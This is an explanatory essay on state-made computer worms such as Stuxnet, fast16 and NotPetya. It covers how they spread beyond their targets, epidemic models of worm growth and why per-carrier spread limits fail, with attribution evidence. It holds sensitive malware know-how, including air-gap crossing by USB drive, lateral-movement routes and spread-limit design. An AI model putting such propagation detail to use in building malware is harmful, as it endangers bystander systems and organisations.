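# State-made computer worms and cyber weapons: how they spread beyond their targets, and what this teaches about containing AI

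## What state-made worms are and how they come to be known

Stuxnet is a computer worm that sabotaged uranium-enrichment machinery at Natanz, in Iran. Most accounts name the United States and Israel as its makers. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, reported it as a program that spread through USB drives. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, published in February 2011 by the American security company Symantec, reports roughly 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. Very few of those computers can have had any connection to uranium enrichment.

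A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person passing it on. Worms existed before states took an interest in them. In November 1988, a graduate student at Cornell released one that reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time, but did not alter their files (Heckel, 2024, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*). Hobbyists also wrote most of the worms of the early 2000s, which spread fast and did little else. A state's worm is usually built to reach a particular target and do something there.

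A worm's *payload* is the part that does the intended harm or spying, as distinct from the part that spreads the worm. Stuxnet's payload rewrote the instructions on industrial controllers. To reach those controllers, Stuxnet needed *exploits*, which are techniques or pieces of code that use a software flaw to gain access or control. Four of the flaws it used were *zero-days*, flaws that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix.

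NotPetya, which wrecked computers in Ukraine and then around the world in June 2017, had a cruder payload. It was disguised as ransomware, but victims couldn't recover their scrambled disks even if they paid. That makes it a *wiper*, which is malware (malicious software) that destroys data or makes it unrecoverable. It arrived in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. This is a *supply-chain attack*, one that reaches victims through software or a supplier they already trust. It then spread from the first infected machine in a company to others on the same network, which is called *lateral movement*.

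There was no such easy way into Natanz, because the plant had an *air gap*, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. An air gap also makes malware harder to control. Operators normally send instructions to malware and receive its reports through a *command server*. Stuxnet had command servers, but its makers could not count on the worm reaching those servers from inside the plant.

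### Why a state would let software spread by itself

A worm is useful mainly when its operator cannot log in to the target. Symantec describes such a case in its reconstruction of the Stuxnet operation, which the company labels speculation. Engineers program industrial controllers from ordinary Windows computers that often have no connection even to the plant's internal network. The attackers could plausibly get an infected USB drive to an insider or a contractor, but they could not reach the computer that programmed the target controllers, and they may not have known which one it was. The worm therefore had to spread from computer to computer until it reached the right one. Because that computer probably had no outside connection, the worm had to carry everything the sabotage required from the start.

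The makers of fast16 had a different reason for making it spread. Almost nobody had heard of this 2005 sabotage tool until SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) described it in April 2026. It altered the results of engineering simulations. An engineer who distrusts a result will run the calculation again on another computer, and a different answer would reveal that something was wrong. By copying itself to the machines around it, fast16 made it more likely that they would all produce the same wrong answer. NotPetya's makers seem to have wanted to hit a great many organisations at once.

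A state that releases a worm gives up control over it. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argues that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another in cyber operations, so that a gain in one tends to reduce the other two. By control he means control over the system an attacker has entered and over the effects produced through it. A worm is a rather clear example of the trade-off, because a person at a keyboard can look at each new machine and stop, while a worm's programmer has to make those decisions beforehand, for machines nobody has seen yet, and write them into the code. Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer leaves out several key factors when he concludes that cyber operations are of limited use to states. That may be so, but the state loses control over a released worm whether or not the operation was useful.

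The loss is also a matter of degree, because self-spreading software can be built to limit where it spreads. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes an early version of Stuxnet that travelled only inside engineering project files, on removable drives or when people shared the files. Its makers later added more aggressive ways of spreading. The makers of fast16 built it to copy itself only within a local network.

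### What a state may get that it did not want

The most obvious unintended consequence is that the worm infects *bystanders*, people or organisations that the operation was not aimed at. Infection does not always lead to damage. Stuxnet infected systems at Chevron, the American oil company, without harming them, because its payload stayed dormant. Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting viral spread*, use this case to argue that Stuxnet was a discriminating weapon. Rowe, writing on how cyberwarfare reaches civilians, concluded nearly the opposite from Stuxnet, that collateral costs can be significant regardless of what is first claimed about them. Even when the payload stays dormant, somebody has to find the worm, work out whether it is dangerous and remove it.

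Spread also leads to discovery. Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years and came to light after it had left Natanz and begun crashing computers elsewhere, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a 2026 report from the computer security news site Zero Day. Once victims know about malware, they can respond fairly simply by revoking passwords, fixing the flaws and deleting it, as Maschmeyer pointed out in Lawfare. Fast16, which kept to local networks, escaped public notice for two decades. This suggests that limiting spread helps malware stay hidden, but two cases are not many, and fast16 may also have escaped notice because it did not install itself where it found common security products.

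Others may take the tool and use it. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept for itself until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the Berlin think tank Interface, counts it as a loss of operational control to leave reusable malware and exploits behind, or to release a worm without a reliable *kill switch*, a condition or signal that makes malware stop.

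Opponents learn, too. In 2005, engineers who got odd results would have blamed their mathematics or perhaps the software, since most people still trusted computers. After Stuxnet, sabotage is an obvious suspicion. This suspicion may have partly helped the attackers. Zero Day reports that Iranian engineers lost confidence in their own equipment, which also slowed the programme.

A state's cyber weapons can also harm its own side. Most governments hold Russia responsible for NotPetya, yet the worm hit Rosneft, Russia's biggest oil producer, as Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp record in their dossier for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents. NotPetya also hit American firms such as Merck and FedEx, so an exploit the NSA had held ended up harming companies in its own country.

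### The main cases

Two of the operations below, SolarWinds and Hafnium, were not worms, but they raise the same problems. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) cites the SolarWinds compromise as evidence that a trusted update can deliver malware at scale. In the Hafnium operation, the attackers left web shells (small hidden programs that give remote access) on many mail servers, where other intruders could use them.

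| Case | Date | Suspected state | Intended target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | Built 2005, described 2026 | United States, Israel or an ally | Simulations of nuclear detonations, probably in Iran | Effect on the engineers unknown |
| Stuxnet | Spreading versions 2009–10; first installed 2007 | United States and Israel | Centrifuges at Natanz | Damaged centrifuges, then infected computers worldwide |
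| WannaCry | May 2017 | North Korea | None publicly established | Locked computers in many countries, including hospitals' |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | Russia | Ukrainian organisations | Destroyed data in Ukraine and at multinational companies |
| SolarWinds | 2020 | Russia | Selected government agencies and companies | Doctored update put a hidden way in on customers' systems |
| Hafnium | 2021 | China | Organisations running Microsoft Exchange mail servers | Leftover access open to other attackers |

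Even the dates depend on which events a source counts. SentinelLABS puts fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, in effect measuring to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Zero Day in effect measures to Stuxnet's preparation, and treats the two as contemporaries because someone registered the domains for Stuxnet's command servers in November 2005, less than three months after the date stamped in the fast16 code.

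### What the evidence can establish

Almost everything in that table comes from outsiders combining several kinds of evidence, not from states admitting what they did. The different kinds of evidence help establish different things.

Code analysis is best at showing what a program can do. SentinelLABS found that fast16 carried 101 rules for recognising and altering other software. It turned the rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of programs from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and the strongest matches pointed to three engineering packages, but SentinelLABS could only guess at the purpose of the tampering. In May 2026 Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of the three, LS-DYNA, as a target and identified another, AUTODYN. It also found that the main tampering routines begin only when the density of the simulated material passes 30 grams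 per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion.

That is very specific, but it does not identify a country. The physicist David Albright points to Iran because of the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, but says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Symantec was also uncertain where Stuxnet's target was. The summary of its 2011 dossier describes the target as an industrial system "likely in Iran, such as a gas pipeline or power plant".

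Infection logs are better evidence of the route a worm took. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the machines it had passed through, possibly so that its makers could tell whether it had reached its target. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Few samples from the earliest wave survived, however, and a recorded date is wrong if the computer's clock was wrong. The logs also show where the worm entered, which may not be where it was meant to go. Symantec calls the five organisations the targets of the attack, while Kaminska and colleagues describe them as unwitting contractors through whom the attackers hoped to reach Natanz.

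Security companies also have telemetry, which is data from the computers they protect or the traffic they can watch. From 20 July 2010 Symantec monitored connections to Stuxnet's command servers, and most of the infected machines it saw were in Iran. On 22 August Symantec stopped seeing new infections there, most likely because Iran had blocked outgoing connections to those servers, not because the worm had stopped spreading. Telemetry counts only machines that can report, so it misses those behind an air gap, which are the ones of most interest.

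Leaks can reveal things that code analysis cannot. The Shadow Brokers' material included an NSA list of drivers (low-level system programs) that the agency's operators might find on a computer they had entered, with advice on when to pull back. The advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This is the main public reason to suspect that the United States or an ally was behind fast16, but it is indirect evidence. It suggests that the NSA knew of the tool and did not want its operators to interfere with it. Leakers also have their own motives. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp note that exposing American capabilities suited Russia.

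Governments can draw on sources that companies lack. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* explains that investigators compare the intruders' methods, malware and infrastructure with what they know of an attacker's motives. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, adds human and signals intelligence. Lin distinguishes between the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and argues that identifying any of them involves some factual uncertainty. The public case for attributing NotPetya to Russia is unusually detailed. In February 2018, the United States, Britain and several other governments blamed Russia, and in 2020 American prosecutors indicted six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Russia denies responsibility.

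An indictment offers more than most official statements because it names people and sets out what they allegedly did, but it remains an accusation until a court hears it. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* reports that only some official statements mention evidence and few give a level of confidence. Readers in other countries also discount private findings. For example, the Chinese security company Antiy rated the fast16 research highly but still titled its response *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*.

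It is harder to establish what a worm's makers intended than who they were. Kaminska and colleagues think that code can go a long way towards revealing intent. They conclude that Stuxnet's makers wanted to avoid wider damage, because it activated its payload only if it found a very particular arrangement of equipment, and that NotPetya's makers did not care to, because it had no such test. This reasoning seems right about the precautions the makers took, but it is less secure about what they wanted to happen. Stuxnet's code is consistent both with Kaminska and colleagues' view that its spread beyond Iran was very probably unintentional and with Symantec's suggestion that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach their target.

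Analysts disagree about NotPetya in the same way. It spread through organisations' internal networks and did not scan the open internet. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, says this was probably an attempt to keep the worm more targeted, which failed because multinational companies with offices in Ukraine had global networks. Kaminska and colleagues see it as a way to get past the usual defences and part of a design to spread as widely and quickly as possible. The damage to Rosneft does not show that the wide spread was a mistake, because a government could foresee a loss to one of its own companies and go ahead anyway, and the malware would look the same in either case.

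## How a worm grows, and why limiting each copy does not limit the total

Since a worm's makers must fix its rules of spread in advance, the number of computers it infects depends on quantities they can only estimate. The simplest model of how that number grows comes from the study of epidemics:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected computers at time t, and dI/dt is the rate at which that number grows. N is the number of vulnerable computers the worm can reach. β is the number of computers that one infected computer infects per unit of time while almost all the others are still clean. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has not yet infected. As the worm spreads, this share shrinks and more attempts land on computers that already have a copy.

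If the outbreak starts with I₀ infected computers, the solution is

I(t) = N / (1 + ((N − I₀)/I₀) · e^(−βt))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The curve is S-shaped. It is close to exponential at first and flattens as I approaches N.

Suppose there are 100,000 vulnerable machines and 10 initial infections, and β is 0.1 per day, so that each infected computer infects another about every ten days. Half the machines are infected after ln(9,999)/0.1 days, or about 92. On day 46 the worm has reached only 1% of them, and an observer could easily conclude that it would not spread much further. Doubling β cuts the time to reach half the machines to 46 days, and starting with one infection instead of ten adds only 23 days. In every case, the worm eventually infects all 100,000 machines.

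Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this equation to traffic from Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001. They estimated that each infected server at first found about 1.8 other vulnerable servers per hour, but only about 0.7 when the worm became active again on 1 August. The code had not changed, so they inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. Code Red picked addresses at random, so with fewer vulnerable servers, each attempt was less likely to find one. β therefore depends on the network as well as the worm, and the worm's author only partly controls it.

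### The reproduction number

In the equation above, no computer ever recovers, so the worm always reaches all of them. In practice, people clean or replace infected machines. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of computers that one infected computer infects. If owners clean infected machines at a rate γ, then R at the start of an outbreak is β/γ. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) gives this formula for both diseases and computer viruses. With β at 0.1 per day, R is 0.5 if a computer stays infected for five days on average, and 2 if it stays infected for twenty.

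When R is below 1, each generation of infections is on average smaller than the one before. One initial infection leads to an average of R more, then R², and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − R), counting the first. That total is 10 infections at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. When R is above 1, growth can continue until vulnerable machines run out.

Small errors in R are therefore dangerous. If a designer aims for 0.9 and R turns out 10 percent lower or higher, each seed leads to about 5 infections (R = 0.81) or about 100 (R = 0.99). A somewhat larger error takes R past 1, where the formula no longer applies and the total depends on the size of the network. In the example of 100,000 machines, if 10 are infected at the start and cleaned computers stay immune, a worm with R = 0.9 infects about 100 computers before it dies out. With R = 1.1 it infects about 17,600, unless it dies out early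 by chance.

The designer also cannot measure R properly before release. A trial on a test network measures R only for that network, but R after release depends on how strangers connect their computers and how soon they notice something is wrong.

### Limits on each carrier

Limiting how many computers each carrier may infect does not by itself limit a worm's total spread. Suppose a USB stick may infect three computers and then stops. If each infected computer infects m sticks on average, it can lead to 3m more infected computers, so R can reach 3m. With m = 1, R can be 3, and the tenth generation alone could contain 59,049 computers without any stick exceeding its limit. To guarantee that R stays below 1, m must be below one third.

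The programmer sets the limit of three, but m depends on how many sticks people plug into an infected machine, which the programmer can only guess. If most sticks are only ever plugged into one or two vulnerable computers, R is low because of people's habits, and the limit has hardly any effect. Stuxnet's makers gave it a three-infection limit of this kind.

Limiting each copy does not limit the total, because every newly infected computer starts with a fresh allowance. A limit that copies inherit would limit the total. If each copy recorded how many generations separated it from the first, and the fourth generation could not spread, even at R = 3 one initial infection would lead to about 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 infected computers in all.

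### The Morris worm

The worm of November 1988 is the first well-documented case of a spread control that failed. It was written not by a state but by Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student who wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction. Morris also wanted the worm to go unnoticed, and several copies could slow a computer enough to reveal it. The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy, and normally did not install another if it did. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he made the worm install itself anyway in one out of seven such cases.

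Because of that exception, the number of copies could keep growing after the worm had run out of new computers. The growth model treats an attempt on an infected machine as wasted, but Morris's rule turned one in seven of those attempts into another copy. Morris relied on shutdowns to clear out the copies, since people typically shut their machines down every week or two.

In effect, the copies had a reproduction number, the average number of successors each one left. Once nearly every machine within reach has the worm, a copy that makes fewer than seven attempts to infect between shutdowns leaves less than one successor on average, and the copies die out. A copy that makes seventy leaves ten. According to the court, shutdowns would have stopped copies from piling up if Morris had estimated the rate of reinfection correctly, but his estimate was much too low.

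Programmers who took the worm apart found flaws in the check besides the ratio, so a better ratio might not have been enough. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes timing flaws. When several copies arrived on a machine within seconds of each other, some failed to complete the check and then ignored all later ones. Even a copy that was due to quit kept guessing passwords for a while before it did. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, reads the one-in-seven rule a little differently from the court. On his reading of the code, one copy in seven skipped the check and never took part in thinning out the others. He thought this could make the number of copies on a local network grow exponentially.

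People noticed the worm because of the overload it caused. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it arrived too late to help. The court attributes the delay to a clogged network. Eichin and Rochlis report that some sites had shut off their mail to keep the worm out, and that the warning was stuck at one major mail relay for about 20 hours.

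The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is uncertain. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, found no official count. It reports that the press figure apparently came from MIT's estimate that 10% of its own machines were infected, which someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

### Slammer and human reaction time

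Morris had hours to notice his mistake, but Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, left people only minutes to react. Nobody has shown that a state made it, and its author was still unknown when Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) analysed it in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. They found that it infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

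At first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same researchers' *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). At that pace, one infected computer becomes 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Moore and colleagues put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, while the rate that Staniford and colleagues fitted to the same outbreak implies about 23 minutes. Estimates of a worm's speed can differ considerably even in hindsight and with good data.

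Administrators responded quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and safe to block. The blocking relieved congestion, but Moore and colleagues conclude that it did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had released a fix before the flaw became public, but the victims had not installed it.

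Slammer had no destructive payload. Its copies sent out so much traffic that they competed with one another for bandwidth, which slowed the worm after about three minutes. The same traffic cut off whole sites, put cash machines out of action and led to cancelled flights. A worm that spreads this aggressively does harm even if its payload stays dormant on machines that are not its target.

If a speed limit had made Slammer a hundred times slower, it would have doubled about every 14 minutes, and each infected computer would have become roughly 19 in an hour instead of tens of thousands. The filters might then have made a difference. But administrators noticed Slammer because it flooded their networks, and a slower version would have produced much less traffic for them to notice.

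### Local networks and the limits of the model

Staniford and colleagues point out that the growth equation holds the number of vulnerable machines fixed, although people patch them and switch them off at night. It also assumes that every infected machine spreads the worm at the same rate and is equally likely to reach any other, and it ignores spread behind firewalls. Patching reduces both the number of machines that a randomly searching worm can infect and the chance that each attempt finds one. A computer that is switched off can't infect others, but it may still have the worm when it comes back on.

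Researchers still build on this equation. *E-UDE* (Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) adds terms for defensive responses and network congestion, and a neural network to capture whatever the equations miss. On Code Red data, the model's error was about 66% lower than that of an older model built around the same growth term. Some of that improvement must come from the neural network's flexibility, but the extra terms probably help too, because the error was also about 39% lower than that of an earlier model with its own neural network.

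For containment, the most important omission is clustering. Computers in one office have many connections to each other and few to computers elsewhere. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* notes that R is easy to define when every machine can infect every other equally easily, but that it is unclear how to apply R to a general network, where it could differ for each machine. *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases* handles clustering by separating spread within a local network from spread between networks, and observes that a worm can spread very quickly within a local network once it is past the firewall.

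An average across all infected computers can hide the few infections that carry a worm to new places. Suppose a worm infects all 50 computers in any office it enters. To keep spreading from office to office, it needs only slightly more than one outside infection for every 50 computers. Most of the infected computers would never infect anything outside their own office, so a designer who tested the worm on a handful of them might well see no escape.

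Rules about where a worm may go therefore change the outcome more than rules about how fast it may spread. In the example with 100,000 machines, cutting β to a tenth moves the halfway point from 92 days to about two and a half years, but the model still ends with every machine infected. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) likewise derives that, for worms that search at random, the time to infect a given share of machines is inversely proportional to the scanning rate, so a limit on scanning gives administrators time to act. If people keep cleaning machines at the same pace, a slow enough worm has an R below 1 and dies out, but people can clean up a worm only after they have found it.

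A rule that confines copies to their local network lowers N instead. If that network has 500 vulnerable machines, the worm can infect all 500 but no more, however large β is, unless something else carries it out of the network. The makers of fast16 used a local-address rule. Physical distance can have a similar effect. *The Opportunistic Transmission of Wireless Worms between Mobile Devices* (2008) models worms that pass only between nearby devices and finds that no epidemic is possible below a critical density of devices.

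But the restriction has to be absolute. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, aimed seven of every eight attempts at addresses in its own part of the internet and the eighth at an address anywhere. Staniford and colleagues think this helped the worm spread, because the local attempts quickly found clusters of vulnerable machines and the occasional distant one could start a new cluster of infections.

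Complete separation from the network worked in 1988. Eichin and Rochlis judged disconnecting inconvenient but very effective, and GAO reports that the worm did not affect classified government systems, which had no physical link to the internet. A rule based on addresses is weaker, because an address doesn't reliably show who owns a computer or where it will be tomorrow. Someone can carry an infected laptop from one office to another, and a company may treat its sites in a dozen countries as one internal network.

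## How Stuxnet spread towards an isolated plant and far beyond it

Stuxnet's makers relied on people taking computers and USB sticks into the Natanz plant, which its air gap did not prevent. They needed to reach a computer running Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers for the centrifuges' valves and motors. Engineers often move data to and from such computers on removable drives, as Symantec points out, so somebody could carry the code at least part of the way.

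### The version somebody carried in

Stuxnet 0.5, the earliest version recovered, relied heavily on people to spread it. It travelled only in project files for Siemens's Step 7 software, so it could not infect a computer without that software. In *To kill a centrifuge*, the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner concludes that somebody had to install it directly, most likely on a portable engineering computer, or pass on a USB stick with an infected file. In November 2007 an unknown person uploaded a copy to a public scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

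Journalists have since published two accounts of who took the worm into the plant. In one of them, *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who posed as a mechanic and brought the worm in on a USB drive. He either installed it himself or infected the computer of an engineer at the plant, according to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) dates this to around September 2007.

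In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai, installed equipment containing the malware at Natanz in 2007 (summarised in Aksunger, 2024, *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*). The equipment was supposedly a water pump, but Langner objected, in comments that SecurityWeek published, that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet.

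The two accounts disagree about the man's nationality and what he carried, but they agree that a person with access took the first version into the plant in 2007. That fits the upload of November 2007, but Symantec had already published the upload date in 2013, so the match only weakly confirms the accounts.

By 2009 the makers seem to have needed another way into the plant. On 22 June, twelve days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading, they compiled a new version that could spread by itself. The new version attacked the system that sets the centrifuges' speed, whereas version 0.5 had attacked their valves. Langner suggests that the attackers could no longer infect authorised people's computers directly, or that they had no access to the outside firms that installed the speed controls. He adds that a self-spreading version could have found secret nuclear sites that the attackers did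 not know about.

### The routes and what each was for

Stuxnet crossed the air gap on removable drives, which were also the only likely way to reach a programming computer that was on no network. The June 2009 version used Autorun, a Windows feature that can start a program when someone plugs in a drive. iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, which draws on Symantec's Kevin Hogan, suggests that this version did not spread readily enough. In March 2010 the makers replaced Autorun with a zero-day flaw in the way Windows handles shortcut files, so a person only had to view an infected drive's contents to infect the computer. The worm also hid its files, so the drive's owner had no reason to stop lending it.

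Once a USB stick had brought the worm into an office, two flaws in Windows let it spread across the local network without anyone's help. One was in the software that manages printers, and Microsoft did not fix it until September 2010, although a security magazine had described it in April 2009. Microsoft had fixed the other in 2008, so it worked only on computers that lacked the fix. Spreading this way made the worm more likely to reach a computer that ran Step 7, or one whose user swapped sticks with somebody who had such a computer.

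Stuxnet could spread without exploiting a software flaw by copying itself to network shares, the drives and folders that one computer opens to others. It used the permissions of whoever had logged in, so even an up-to-date computer could be infected. The worm also logged in to servers running WinCC, the Siemens software for monitoring industrial equipment, with a password that Siemens had built into the product. Such servers are found mainly where people run control systems, so this route led the worm towards the kind of site it targeted.

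Later versions also still spread through infected project files. A contractor who writes a plant's controller program hands the project over to the client, and the worm started when the client's engineer opened it. This was the most selective route, because few people other than those who program Siemens controllers open such files.

Peer-to-peer updates only reached machines that were already infected. When two infected computers on the same network found each other, they compared version numbers, and the one with the newer version sent a copy to the other. A command server could update a computer that was online, and that computer would update infected neighbours that were not. In a plant with no outside connection, one USB stick carrying a newer version could update every infected machine on the network. According to Symantec, the command servers for version 0.5 could do little more than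 deliver new code, so the makers could replace the worm but could not direct it in detail.

Symantec describes all of Stuxnet's methods of spreading over networks as local. Unlike Code Red and Slammer, the worm did not search the internet for victims. It reached other countries because organisations share files, USB sticks and networks with one another.

### What the counts measure

The figure of about 100,000 infected computers comes from messages the worm sent to its command servers. These messages gave each computer's name, addresses and version of Windows, and showed whether it had Step 7. They came from over 40,000 external internet addresses, and roughly 60% of the computers were in Iran. The true Iranian share was probably higher, because new infections there stopped showing up in late August. *Stuxnet* (2014), a study by the Russian security company Kaspersky, gives a figure of hundreds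 of thousands but does not explain it.

Symantec used the histories stored in the worm's copies to trace roughly 12,000 infections back to 10 initial infections at five organisations. The 12,000 infections covered 1,800 network domains (named groups of computers, each usually belonging to one organisation). Symantec did not name the five organisations, but Kaspersky worked out their probable identities from more than 2,000 files of its own.

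| Probable company | Business | Initial infections | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 | The same computer caught the worm both times |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 | The March infection spread very widely, the other two hardly at all |
| Neda | Control systems for oil, gas and power | July 2009 | No spread outside the company |
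| Control Gostar Jahed | Industrial automation | July 2009 | No spread outside the company |
| "Kala", probably Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge development | Three computers in May 2010 | Further spread from at least one of the three |

The worm first infected Foolad Technic about 12 hours after its makers compiled it. Kaspersky thinks this almost rules out a USB stick, which could hardly have travelled from the makers to Isfahan so quickly. If so, the makers had some other way into a contractor's network. A wrong computer clock could also explain the short interval.

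The March 2010 variant, which had a single starting point at Behpajooh, accounts for 69% of the 12,000 infections, or about 8,300. The other nine starting points together account for about 3,700, an average of roughly 400 each. The code does not explain the difference, because the April 2010 variant was almost identical and also started at Behpajooh, among other places.

Symantec offers two explanations. The March infection may have begun in a part of the company with looser security, or the sample may be misleading. The reconstructed infections amount to only about an eighth of the number of computers that reported to the command servers, and very few copies from June 2009 survived. A chain of infections appears in the data only if somebody recovered a copy from it. The finding of "no spread outside the company" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because copies of the June version could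 have left without anyone recovering them.

### Why the limit on USB sticks did not hold it in

Stuxnet's makers tried to limit its spread by USB stick. The worm deleted its files from a stick after that stick had infected three computers, and it copied itself to new sticks only while the infection was less than 21 days old. In 2010 the security writer Bruce Schneier took these to be limits on the worm as a whole, meaning it should have infected three more computers and then erased itself. He wondered whether a programming mistake had prevented this.

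Symantec's analysis of the code suggests that the worm could have spread this widely without a mistake. The limit of three infections applied only to each individual USB stick, and Symantec describes no similar limit on the network routes. Symantec attributes all three initial infections at a company called Kala to a single stick, which seems to have reached its limit in about five hours on 11 May 2010. The last two infections were 17 seconds apart by the computers' own clocks. The worm continued to spread from Kala after the stick had reached its limit.

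The March variant probably left Behpajooh through ordinary business. The first infected machine changed its network address after six days, which Kaspersky takes as a hint that it was a laptop that only sometimes connected to the company's network. On 24 April, a month after the first infection, the worm reached a network that Kaspersky identifies as most likely that of Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Zetter found, in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, that Behpajooh's website mentioned installing Siemens controllers and Step 7 at a steel plant in the same area.

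The steelmaker had many computers and dealt with dozens of other firms. Within two or three months the worm had infected thousands of systems, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. The spread therefore depended heavily on the worm passing once from one organisation to another.

The makers had chosen these companies because their engineers might visit Natanz or send files there. But the contractors also had other clients, and the worm spread to them in the same way. The worm ran its payload only after checking the industrial equipment, but it had no comparable limit on where it copied itself.

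### The dispute over an escape from Natanz

In the best-known account of the spread, by contrast, the worm was already inside Natanz and got out by accident. This account comes from *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) in the New York Times, which drew on current and former American, European and Israeli officials, all of whom spoke anonymously. They said an error in the code had let the worm onto an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer left the plant and went online, the worm did not detect that its surroundings had changed and began to copy itself around the world. One official who briefed President Obama suspected that the Israelis had changed the code, but Sanger writes that it is unclear who introduced the error.

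Sanger and his colleagues first assumed that the makers had released the worm outside the plant, hoping it would get in. He said "we had it backward" in a radio interview that GBH summarises in *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012).

The infection records support his original assumption. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that Liam O'Murchu of Symantec concluded from these records that all the infections had begun outside Natanz. Zetter likewise describes an attack that went through the contractors first.

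The mechanism in Sanger's account is also hard to reconcile with the code. Connecting an infected computer to the internet would not by itself have sent the worm around the world, because its methods of spreading over networks worked locally. The recovered versions could also spread outside the plant without misidentifying their surroundings, because they copied themselves to any ordinary Windows computers they could reach.

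The records do not quite rule out an escape from Natanz, however. If a contractor carried the worm in and an engineer later carried it out, every later copy would still trace back to the contractor. This may have happened, but it is not needed to explain the largest outbreak, which in Kaspersky's reconstruction spread directly from Behpajooh's network to the steelmaker's.

Sanger's officials may have described a real change inaccurately. The variant that spread so widely was new in March 2010, and its makers had just added a much more effective way to spread by USB stick. Someone explaining this to a president could have called it a modification that went too far, in which case the "error" was more a bad decision than a bug. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the officials' account with most of the technical evidence.

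Version 0.5 kept no infection history, so if an insider installed it at Natanz and it spread outwards from there, nobody could tell. In 2013 Symantec reported that over the previous year its sensors had still found a small number of dormant copies in project files around the world. This version spread only through one kind of file, which kept the numbers low but did not confine it to Iran. Symantec also knows of further versions that nobody has recovered, and these could have followed other paths.

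The records also do not show when the self-spreading versions reached the controllers at Natanz. Zetter, whose account centres on the contractor route, writes that it is unclear how long this took.

### How the spread exposed the operation

The 2009 version was nearly discovered within a month. On 22 July, an engineer at Neda wrote on a Siemens user forum that every PC at his company was showing the same error in a Step 7 file. He suspected a virus that spread on flash drives, because files he moved by CD or DVD caused no trouble. He was right, but his virus scans found nothing. Zetter found no sign in the discussion that anyone solved the problem.

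In June 2010, a customer in Iran called in the Belarusian company VirusBlokAda because computers there kept crashing and restarting. On 17 June the company reported the worm and the shortcut flaw it used. Only the 2010 variants used that flaw, so the company had found one of them, less than three months after the March variant first infected a computer at Behpajooh. The 2009 version had by then gone unnoticed for almost a year.

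Stuxnet's makers lost the tools they had relied on. Two stolen signing certificates had made parts of the worm look like legitimate drivers, and in July the company that had issued them revoked both. Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw in August and the printer flaw in September. By the end of September, Symantec had published a detailed analysis of the worm, including how it altered industrial controllers.

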